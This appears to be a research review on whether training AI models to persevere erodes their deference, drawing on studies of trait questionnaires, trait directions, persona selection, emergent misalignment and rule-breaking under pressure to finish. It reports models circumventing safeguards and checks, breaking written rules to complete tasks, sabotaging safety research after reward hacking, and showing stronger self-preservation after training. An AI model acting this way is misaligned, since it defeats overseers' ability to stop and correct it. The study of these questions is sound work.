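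Unrelated traits can look like one trait if models tend to agree or disagree with statements regardless of content. Suppose models answer a perseverance scale and an obedience scale that contain only forward statements, and this bias accounts for 80% of the variation on each. If each model's bias is the same on both scales, the scores will correlate at 0.8 even if the traits are unrelated. If the obedience scale had only reversed statements, the correlation would be −0.8. The two halves of Duckworth's grit scale could therefore look like opposites in models, because only the consistency statements are reversed. A scale with equal numbers of forward and reversed statements cancels the bias, so DeYoung and colleagues' industriousness and politeness scales, which include both kinds, are a better choice.

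The bias also makes models' answers look reliable on questionnaires with few reversed statements. Across 29 instruments, the larger the share of reversed statements, the less a model's answers within a scale agreed with one another (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 for people). On scales with hardly any reversed statements, the models' reliability was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally call excellent. On balanced scales, it fell to around zero.

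More capable models had less of this bias. The ten proprietary models were no more biased than the median person on conscientiousness and agreeableness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions. Companies have also released stronger models since the tests in April and May 2026, so the best current models are probably somewhat less biased. Size made little difference among the downloadable models, although the largest had 70 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest.

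The 81–90% figure is also a share, so it could be high because models differ widely in bias or because they hardly differ in personality. Both seem to be true here. The models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of each scale, while the people's were spread out. Comparing models may therefore understate how strongly a trait correlates with other measures, as comparing West Point cadets did for ability.

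The test also cannot detect flattering self-descriptions. A model that claims to work hard and denies being lazy answers both kinds of statement consistently, and Meyer and colleagues note that such answers count as trait variation. Passing the test would therefore leave open the same dispute that psychologists have about halo in people's self-ratings.

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked about obedience more directly. They had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 scales between opposite words, including one from obedient to rebellious. They then placed the models among 2,000 fictional characters that volunteers had rated on the same scales.

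*Ousiometrics* (2021) describes the main dimensions on which these characters differ. One runs from fool to hero, with traits such as purposeful, capable and intelligent at the hero end. Another runs from angel to demon, with traits such as virtuous, humble and safe at the angel end. The two dimensions are at right angles, so whether a character is purposeful is little guide to whether he is virtuous.

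Prama and colleagues report scores on the fool–hero and demon–angel dimensions for eight models. These ranged from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was strongly heroic and angelic, to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which leaned towards fool and demon. Across the eight, the two scores have a correlation of 0.96. That figure is probably too high, because the article tends to single out models with extreme scores, but the gap between the commercial models and most of the downloadable ones is large.

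Competence and good conduct most likely correlate across models because developers want both. Two annotators who went through the companies' published principles and technical documents counted 25 mentions of competence, 25 of obedience and 26 of knowledge. A company that is good at training for one is probably good at training for the other, as the five companies with large budgets are. If so, the correlation reflects what companies aim for and doesn't show that competence and good conduct depend on each other.

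The obedience ratings may also add little information beyond the models' other self-ratings. For each closed model, Prama and colleagues predicted every self-rating from the other 463, using only how traits go together in ratings of fictional characters. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.76 to 0.87, but predictions for open models were much less accurate. So when a closed model rates itself as obedient, the rating may follow mostly from the model describing itself as a clever and kindly helper, and it adds little evidence about what the model would do when ordered to stop.

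Prama and colleagues conclude that models' failures in agentic work, where they take actions on their own, contradict the obedience they claim. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* reports a similar mismatch for values and personality. It compared the questionnaire answers of eight open models with how likely they were to answer real users' queries with replies expressing particular values or traits, and the two profiles differed substantially.

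### Comparing personas of one model

In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025) reported that some models, given suitable prompts, answer personality questionnaires reliably and validly, and that the personality set by a prompt also appears in text the model writes. Meyer and colleagues say such reliability figures need re-examination, because a bias towards one end of the scale could produce them.

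However, Serapio-García and colleagues had a model answer as many different characters, each with a short biography, while Meyer and colleagues left every model in its default state. A model playing a careless character can agree that it wastes time and disagree that it gets its work done. In Meyer and colleagues' terms, differences between such answers come from the trait. Both teams could be right, because a model may portray the differences between people consistently and still give answers about its default self that depend on the wording.

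In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined how closely traits go together when a language model portrays a person. They used data from 816 Chinese participants who had completed a Big Five questionnaire and nine others, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, coping and resilience. They gave a model one participant's 20 Big Five answers and had it fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person. After doing this for all 816, they compared the correlations between scales in the model's answers with those in the participants' real answers.

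The simulated correlations closely followed the pattern of the human ones, which accounted for more than 88% of their variance in every model tested. But the simulated correlations were stronger, by a factor of about 1.42 with Gemini 2.5, so a correlation of 0.30 among people became about 0.43 among the personas.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models behave like ideal participants who never misread a question, and so produce correlations free of measurement error. The size of the effect is plausible, since correcting for scales with a reliability of 0.70 would multiply a correlation by 1/0.70, or 1.43. They also found that the models that exaggerated correlations most made the best predictions about individual people.

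The exaggeration could also arise without any error. The model has only 20 answers about each person, and these mostly leave out what makes equally conscientious people differ in resilience, so its guesses about resilience follow conscientiousness too closely. Suppose the Big Five answers can predict real resilience with a correlation of 0.7 at best. The best linear predictor's guesses would then correlate with conscientiousness 1/0.7 times as strongly as real resilience does, which is again about 1.43. The exaggeration would then be weak evidence about psychology, but it would matter in practice because users and developers also describe the character they want in a few words. A persona based on "hard-working engineer" gets the rest of its traits from what the model predicts about such people.

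None of the nine questionnaires measured grit or obedience, and the closest trait they measured was resilience. If the same exaggeration applied to industriousness and politeness, their correlation of 0.18 among people would become about 0.26 among personas. Of 100 personas in the upper half on industriousness, 58 would also be in the upper half on politeness, compared with 56 of 100 people, so the two traits would still be separable. The effect would be larger for traits that are more strongly correlated in people, such as ambition and duty.

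### Trait directions inside a model

Questionnaires depend on what a model writes about itself. Researchers can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A trait direction is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted 385 trait directions from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, using scales from the same survey of fictional characters that Prama and colleagues used.

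For the scale from diligent to lazy, for example, the researchers had the model play five characters known for diligence and five known for laziness in ten situations that would bring out the difference. A second model checked that each reply showed the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations over the replies at each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of 3,584 numbers that can be compared with the list for any other scale.

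This gave them a table of correlations between every pair of the 385 directions. They built a matching table from the volunteers' ratings, in which two scales correlate if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Across the 73,920 pairs, the two tables correlated at 0.77. Some of the agreement could be trivial, because any model trained on text should place "friendly" near "warm". After they removed pairs from clusters of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.71. Naming famous characters in the prompts helped but was not essential. On 220 scales that worked with either kind of prompt, the correlation was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 with only the trait words.

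Two dimensions account for 59% of the variation among the directions. The researchers interpret one as competence and the other as warmth. Diligent–lazy lies mainly along the competence dimension, with knowledgeable–ignorant and vague–precise. Cruel–kind lies mainly along the warmth dimension, with friendly–unfriendly and forgiving–vengeful. Psychologists found much the same two dimensions in the 1960s, when they asked people which personality words go together.

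Diligence is only part of persistence, since a diligent person may drop a task without complaint, and kindness is as poor a substitute for deference in the model as it is in people. The results for diligence and kindness therefore do not show that persistence and deference are separate inside the model. The survey does include obedient–rebellious, but Geng and colleagues do not report how it relates to diligent–lazy. The scale closest to deference in their published ranking of agreement between model and people is resigned–resistant, which came 376th of 385, with an agreement of 0.20 compared with a median of 0.80. The team has released its processed data and code, so calculating the relation between obedience and diligence for both the volunteers and the model would take little work.

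Even that calculation would be about impressions. Psychologists use the term implicit personality theory for people's shared assumptions about which traits go together. For example, someone who learns that a colleague is warm will guess that he is also generous. The volunteers' ratings record this kind of assumption, and the model appears to have picked it up from text. Geng and colleagues split the volunteers into two random halves and found that the halves produced almost identical tables (0.998), which shows that people share the assumptions but not that the assumptions are correct.

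People's impressions of traits like these may not match how the traits affect behavior. In Henry Moon's escalation experiment, ambition and dutifulness had opposite effects on whether people gave up a failing project. An observer would probably expect an ambitious person to be dutiful, since both traits seem like parts of being a good worker. A model that had learned only how people describe one another would make the same prediction.

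Fiction adds a further difficulty, because the method can pick up how a character talks rather than what the character is like. The researchers used the directions to judge 256 other characters from their quoted lines. The resulting profiles agreed moderately with the volunteers' ratings (a median correlation of 0.33 over all 385 scales), but for about one character in 20 the correlation was negative. Little John's blunt speech, for example, made him look cold and selfish, although readers think of him as a warm companion. In a study of obedience, the same error would mean confusing respectful language with doing what one is told.

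### Moving one trait and watching the others

Researchers can also experiment with a trait direction by adding it to a model's activations while the model writes, which can make the output show more or less of the trait. This is called steering. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Persona vectors*, on which Geng and colleagues based their method. Other teams have steered models on refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and following instructions. According to Geng and colleagues, this work tested one or a few directions by their effect on what the model writes, and did not map how the directions relate to one another.

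Their map allows a rough prediction of the side effects. Adding the diligent direction would shift the model's position along the obedient one in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them, with no shift if they were at right angles. Geng and colleagues calculate that the 385 directions effectively occupy about 5.2 dimensions. If all the directions are about equally long, the typical cosine between two of them is 1/√5.2, or about 0.44, ignoring its sign. A push of ten units along one trait would then typically move the model by more than four units along another.

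So steering on a trait chosen at random would probably move many others, some of them near-synonyms. Kindness and diligence should interfere with each other much less, because they lie mainly along different dimensions. The forecast for obedience depends on the missing correlation, and it concerns positions rather than behaviour. Geng and colleagues say their matching tables do not show that the model uses this structure when it writes, and they tested only one small model.

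A simpler way to change a trait is to ask for it in the prompt. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that lowering a model's conscientiousness this way also lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge and on tests of truthfulness and ethics, which developers care about for safety.

However, the result does not show that conscientiousness and good conduct are one trait in the model. A model playing a careless person will give more wrong answers on any test, including an ethics test. Testing whether the model obeys an order to stop would separate the two, because a careless agent can stop as promptly as a careful one. If lowering conscientiousness also made the model ignore such orders, that would be much better evidence that diligence and deference are connected. It would also fit the persona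 selection model, in which a model takes on a whole character rather than a single trait.

Changing a prompt or adding a direction affects a model only while the change is applied, whereas training changes the model itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) follow trait profiles through the stages of training, which is closer to the comparison a developer needs. They also point out that earlier work relied on simplified self-reports and did little to check them against behaviour. Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, and they recommend studying the versions from before that stage.

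## Whether training one trait into a model changes the others

Developers who train a model to persevere at long tasks also need to know what else that training changes. The model could end up like Marta, who stops once she is overruled, or like Jonas, who doesn't. The correlations found in people would help predict which, but only if the same traits also change together when a model is trained.

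### The argument that human traits carry over

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the fullest case that training one trait into a model changes the others. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit most of the ideas to earlier writers.

The argument begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is people talking, and predicting what a person will say next requires some representation of her desires, beliefs and personality. A model that predicts well has therefore learned to imitate many characters. Geng and colleagues found that a model's trait directions matched readers' impressions of fictional characters, which supports this premise.

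The next premise is that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. A conversation with a user is then like dialogue in a story, and the model writes the Assistant's lines.

Post-training makes desired responses to given requests more likely. To predict the wider effects, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that response to that request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character in general. For example, someone who hides a security hole in a customer's program is probably malicious or careless. Training on such programs should make the Assistant more malicious or careless in conversations unrelated to programming.

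If all this is right, training some traits into the Assistant also changes its others, depending on which traits go together in the characters the model has learned. The four engineers can illustrate how large the effect would be. With a correlation of 0.2 between persistence and deference, 28 characters in 100 are persistent and deferential, like Marta, and 22 are persistent but not deferential, like Jonas. Suppose a developer trains only on episodes in which the Assistant works for hours at something it is allowed to do. That practically rules out the 50 characters who lack persistence, so the chance that the Assistant is deferential rises only from 50% to 56%.

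Suppose the Assistant works past a limit in one rewarded episode, and Jonas's type is six times as likely to do this as Marta's. The odds of Marta's type to Jonas's become 28 to 132, so the chance that the Assistant resembles Jonas is over 80%. Real training is less neat, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it as only an update on evidence goes too far. But the example suggests that the content of the training episodes matters much more than the correlation between the traits in people, even if the persona selection model is correct.

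### Evidence that training changes a whole character

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes a similar result in which Claude sabotaged safety research after training that taught it to cheat on programming tasks.

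Training can change other traits as much as the one it targets. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. On three tests of good conduct outside medicine, its scores fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

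Emergent misalignment largely disappears if the prompt asks for the bad behaviour during training, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. The model trains on the same insecure code, but the user has requested it, and afterwards the model behaves normally elsewhere. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play. In the example of the engineers, if they were explicitly asked to ignore the limit, Marta's type would be as likely as Jonas's to work past it, so the episode would leave the odds at 28 to 22.

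This is hard to explain if the model just picks up bad habits from the code, because the code is the same in both cases. But there is an explanation that doesn't involve characters. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique's inventors suggest the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising to the model, so training has less to change.

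Measurements inside models favour the persona account more clearly. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became stronger when the model was emergently misaligned. Misbehaviour increased when they artificially strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The pattern is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned from stories. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns surviving from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, in which case the published findings would overstate how much survives.

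In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned from a particular character's answers in a single field and then showed the same character in fields such as health, careers and car maintenance. A sycophantic character carried over more strongly than an evil one. So one kind of deference can spread from one subject to others as part of a character, although agreeing with whatever a user says is different from stopping when told.

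The other study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), gave a personality test to a model that had learned to associate an invented word with unsafe behaviour. When the word appeared in the model's instructions, its scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness fell and its score for neuroticism rose. Digman found these three traits grouped together in people. Extraversion rose and openness hardly moved, so the model was not just giving less desirable answers on every trait. This is some of the best evidence that human trait structure carries over to models, but a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can be a poor guide to its behaviour. The study also tested a character that was bad in many ways, which reveals little about one that is only stubborn.

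### Behaviour that no character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for hidden purposes. Some researchers picture this agent as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a mask.

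A view in between is the most relevant to perseverance. If post-training rewards a model for holding users' attention, the model could learn a simple mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call a router, that tries one character after another until the user is engaged. The system would then pursue attention even though none of its characters wanted it. A reward for finished tasks could have a similar effect. The model might write as Marta until she would stop, then continue as Jonas, but still answer questions about the Assistant's character as Marta.

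Marks and colleagues also doubt whether the persona account will hold as post-training grows. Programs that learned chess and Go from rewards alone became superhuman without any human characters to draw on, so rewards can produce goal-directed behaviour by themselves. They think this has mostly not happened in assistants because developers train them for conversations that a helpful person could have, and because reusing a character the model already knows is an easy way to fit such training. Post-training expanded greatly in 2025, and in their experience the persona account predicted behaviour as well at the end of the year as at the start. But work that runs unattended for days is less like anything a person in a story does, so the account may predict it less well.

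### Why traits go together in people and in models

The human correlations have causes that are missing in a model:

| Cause | In people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Genes that influence several traits at once | No equivalent |
| Experience | Family, school, friends and work | Text by and about people who had such experiences |
| Consequences | Pay, reputation, dismissal, guilt | Rewards that the developer sets for chosen behaviours |
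| Cost of carrying on | Tiredness, boredom, lost evenings | Computing costs, which the developer pays |

Genes may matter most for perseverance. In Rimfeld and colleagues' study of twins, most of the genetic influences on perseverance also influenced conscientiousness. If these shared influences are why hard-working people also tend to be reliable, that explanation doesn't apply to AI models, which have no genes.

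Defenders of the persona account can reply that a model needs only the results of these causes, which its training text records. A novelist can write a convincing family without knowing any genetics. This reply is good for a model fresh from pre-training but weaker for a heavily post-trained one. In people, the causes keep acting. An engineer who joins a company that cares only about output keeps his genes, and he can still lose his job for ignoring an order. In a model, each round of training changes the same parameters that hold the pattern learned from text, and nothing in the process restores that pattern.

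Some evidence also suggests that models never matched the human pattern of persistence very closely. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how models and people choose their own goals. In one task, most models differed from people in how long they stayed with a goal. In the main task, instructing the models to act as human participants changed little. That prompt didn't specify a personality, so models given a more specific character might still behave more like people.

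### Persistence from rewards and prompts

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that developers use most for agents, strengthens whatever led a model to score highly on a task. If the score counts only finished tasks, it strengthens trying again after a failure, regardless of what sort of character would do so. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a position paper, argues that human raters also contribute to this because they tend to prefer confident responses that complete the task. On this view, the same reward that teaches a model to agree with users also teaches it to go ahead when the conditions for doing so safely are not met.

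OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what such training can lead to. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. In one case, the user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions said to share them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a safeguard to do so. OpenAI suspended access, changed the training, added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time, and then restored limited access.

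Part of the trouble was forgetting. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them kept to its restrictions for longer. An agent that has forgotten a restriction isn't defying anyone. But forgetting can't explain every case, because in another the model wrote in its notes that it was taking certain steps to get around a check.

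This account comes from one company, which published no controls. The new model differed from earlier ones in more than its persistence, and OpenAI changed several things at once before restoring access, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the memory training contributed. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the weeks after it restored access, but the monitor was also running then.

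The comparison with earlier models has another weakness. Earlier models that gave up at a restriction may have been no more deferential than the new one, only less persistent, like Tomas, who had lost interest before the order came. Suppose a model has a 2% chance at every obstacle of choosing a forbidden workaround, and otherwise looks for a permitted one. If it gives up after three obstacles, it breaks a rule in about 6% of tasks. If it continues through 50, it breaks one in about 64%, even though it is just as deferential. To find out whether training has reduced deference, a developer would have to count violations per obstacle as well as per task.

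Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, changed only persistence. They gave four models three administrative jobs that nobody could finish without breaking a written rule. In one, the model had to bring a set of records under a size limit, which meant deleting some that the company had to keep for legal reasons. The models could always stop and report the problem. In one condition, the software added an instruction to finish the job and told the model to keep going whenever it tried to stop, up to six times.

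| Condition | Three open models: runs that broke the rule | One commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure to finish | 38.9% | 0% |
| Pressure to finish, no user present | 68.8% | 27.1% |

The other conditions kept the pressure and added a user. When the user said that he trusted the model and that it should carry on, the open models broke the rule in 65.3% of runs. When he asked the model to give its reasons before each new step, they broke the rule in 41.7% of runs, close to the rate without pressure.

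These figures show that pressure to persist makes rule-breaking more common, but they don't show that the models became less deferential. As in Milgram's experiments, the behavior is ambiguous. A model that deletes the records may be persevering, or it may be obeying the most recent instruction instead of a written rule. Lee and colleagues do not claim that persistence from a prompt is the same as persistence from training.

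The researchers found a partial remedy that leaves the pressure in place. Telling three of the models to keep notes on the basis for each decision cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4% with no user present, compared with 25.0% when a user asked for reasons. The commercial model did as well with notes as with a user asking for reasons, but one open model kept notes in all 48 runs and broke the rule as often as before. Like OpenAI's memory training, the notes may work by keeping the rule in view.

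### Training one trait and measuring the rest

Hunter and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether correlations between traits in people predict the side effects of training. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, cooperation, narcissism, risk-taking and several styles of moral reasoning, and raised them one at a time in three models. One method trained the model on 50 sample answers that showed the trait. Another used reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring how strongly each answer showed the trait. They then measured all 24 traits again.

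Training a model on one trait also changed others, typically by about a quarter as much as the trained trait. To test whether people's traits predicted these side effects, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent and had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlations. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the side effects of training on sample answers. At that level, a side effect predicted to be above average is above average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effects of the same training on the other models predicted the side effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71, which means being right about three times in four.

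Some effects were the opposite of those seen in human psychology. Training a model to be cooperative lowered its agreeableness and its care for the user, and made it comply more with harmful requests (by 0.84 standard deviations). Training it in rule-based ethics, the trait in the set closest to a sense of duty, strengthened its tendency to preserve itself (by 0.57), which matters for an agent that somebody may need to switch off.

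The training method also mattered. The side effects of reinforcement learning and of training on sample answers correlated at only 0.42, even when the target trait was the same. If a trait's side effects depended only on what sort of character has that trait, the two methods should produce more similar side effects. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive".

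Many of the side effects also had little to do with the trait being trained. The average effect of training on other traits predicted the effect of any particular run at 0.58, far better than the human data did. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, these shared changes closely resembled a return to the version before post-training. The model cared less about the user and refused fewer harmful requests, whichever trait was being trained. Training for perseverance could therefore weaken deference by partly undoing earlier post-training, even if the two traits were not linked.

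The test's 24 traits include neither perseverance nor obedience, and the researchers ran each training only once. The scores come from written answers, not from what a model does during a task. The human predictions depend on rough matches between traits and on Claude's knowledge of the literature, so a more careful comparison might find a closer fit. Even so, 0.32 is too low for a developer to rely on.

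### Training deference directly

Developers can train a model to be deferential directly, without relying on deference to follow from another trait. Before the stage of their study in which their model gave bad medical advice, Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to improve a model's conduct. They replaced 5% of its usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded 15 good traits, including corrigibility, or remaining open to human correction. ("Persistently" in their title means that good conduct survives attempts to undo it, not that the model works hard.) Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on the study's own tests of corrigibility and six more of the traits, and on 44 of 53 other tests.

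Most of the gains came from what the training rewarded. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. So rewarding a model for doing as users ask did not make it more honest or careful. But rewarding good conduct in health conversations alone improved 17 of 19 tests outside health. This looks like a character spreading from health to other subjects, as the persona account predicts. It is weaker evidence about how traits correlate in people, because the tests and the training shared traits such as honesty.

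The study also offers some evidence on whether restraint reduces perseverance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, the model with the extra training solved 30.5%, and the one without it solved 23.4%. Solving these tasks takes skill as well as persistence, but a model that had become much more likely to give up would probably have done worse. But the model with the extra training refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5%.

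Deference trained in this way could still wear off, but *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept most of their gain in safety. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, bad medical advice lowered the misalignment score by only 0.08 for the model with the extra training, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. That protection may come from ordinary reinforcement learning, which the comparison model had also missed, rather than from the extra training.

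Developers may find it harder to give a model a deferential character than to train it to behave deferentially. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started from a small model that would help with almost anything. They wrote four sets of principles, for an agent that judges by consequences, one that keeps to moral rules, one that cultivates virtues, and one that is subordinate to human authority. For each set, they trained versions of the model on answers to harmful requests, revised to fit the principles. Some versions were trained on many kinds of harm and others only on harassment or illegal acts. They then asked each model whether it endorsed 360 statements about ethics and authority.

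The models trained on consequences, rules and virtues mostly adopted the outlook of their principles, even when their training covered only one kind of harm. The subordinate models did so least clearly, partly because the broadly trained one hedged its answers. It openly rejected statements about deferring to authority only 5% of the time. It was also the least safe of the four broadly trained models, perhaps because an obedient character obeys whoever is asking. The models trained on virtue were the least willing to defer, much as an employee committed to a principle may refuse her manager.

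The persona account could explain the weak result. Marks and colleagues point out that some traits developers want, such as comfort with being switched off, are rare in fiction. Few fictional heroes both work tirelessly and stop when told to. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about such characters to the training text, and cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that descriptions of well-behaved AI systems in pre-training led to better behaviour in the finished assistant.

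### Predictions for a model trained to be tenacious

Suppose a developer takes a finished assistant and trains it to persist with difficult tasks, all of them permitted. Three accounts of what the training does lead to different expectations:

| Test after training | A whole character changes | Only rewarded behaviour changes | Any training wears away earlier post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations unrelated to tasks | The model seems more industrious and assertive | Little change | The model is less careful and less considerate |
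| An order to stop halfway through a permitted task | It stops about as readily as before | It stops less readily, because stopping never earned a reward | It stops less readily |
| The same order, after equally long training on neutral material | No change | No change | It stops less readily |
| The same order, after rewards for working past limits that the prompt said to ignore | It stops about as readily as before | It stops less readily | It stops less readily |

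The entries under "a whole character changes" are based on the assumption that the model has learned something like the human pattern, in which industriousness goes with assertiveness more than with politeness. If the model instead strongly associates hard work with respect for authority, it should stop *more* readily when told to after the training, which neither of the other accounts predicts. In stories, though, the person who never gives up often ignores orders. A model that learned tenacity from such characters would stop less readily, and this test alone could not distinguish it from a model that had only learned to pursue rewards. Conversations unrelated to tasks could distinguish them, because the model that learned from those characters should sound like a maverick there too.

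None of these studies trained a model to be tenacious and then ordered it to stop. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that comes close, which would train an open model on human feedback and on tasks that reward only completion, in both orders. It would then test whether the model still respects a rule when the temptation to break that rule is greater than any in its training. It would also count how many rounds of completion training it takes to reverse what the model learned from the feedback. If a few rounds are enough, developers would have to train for deference again every time they train for persistence.
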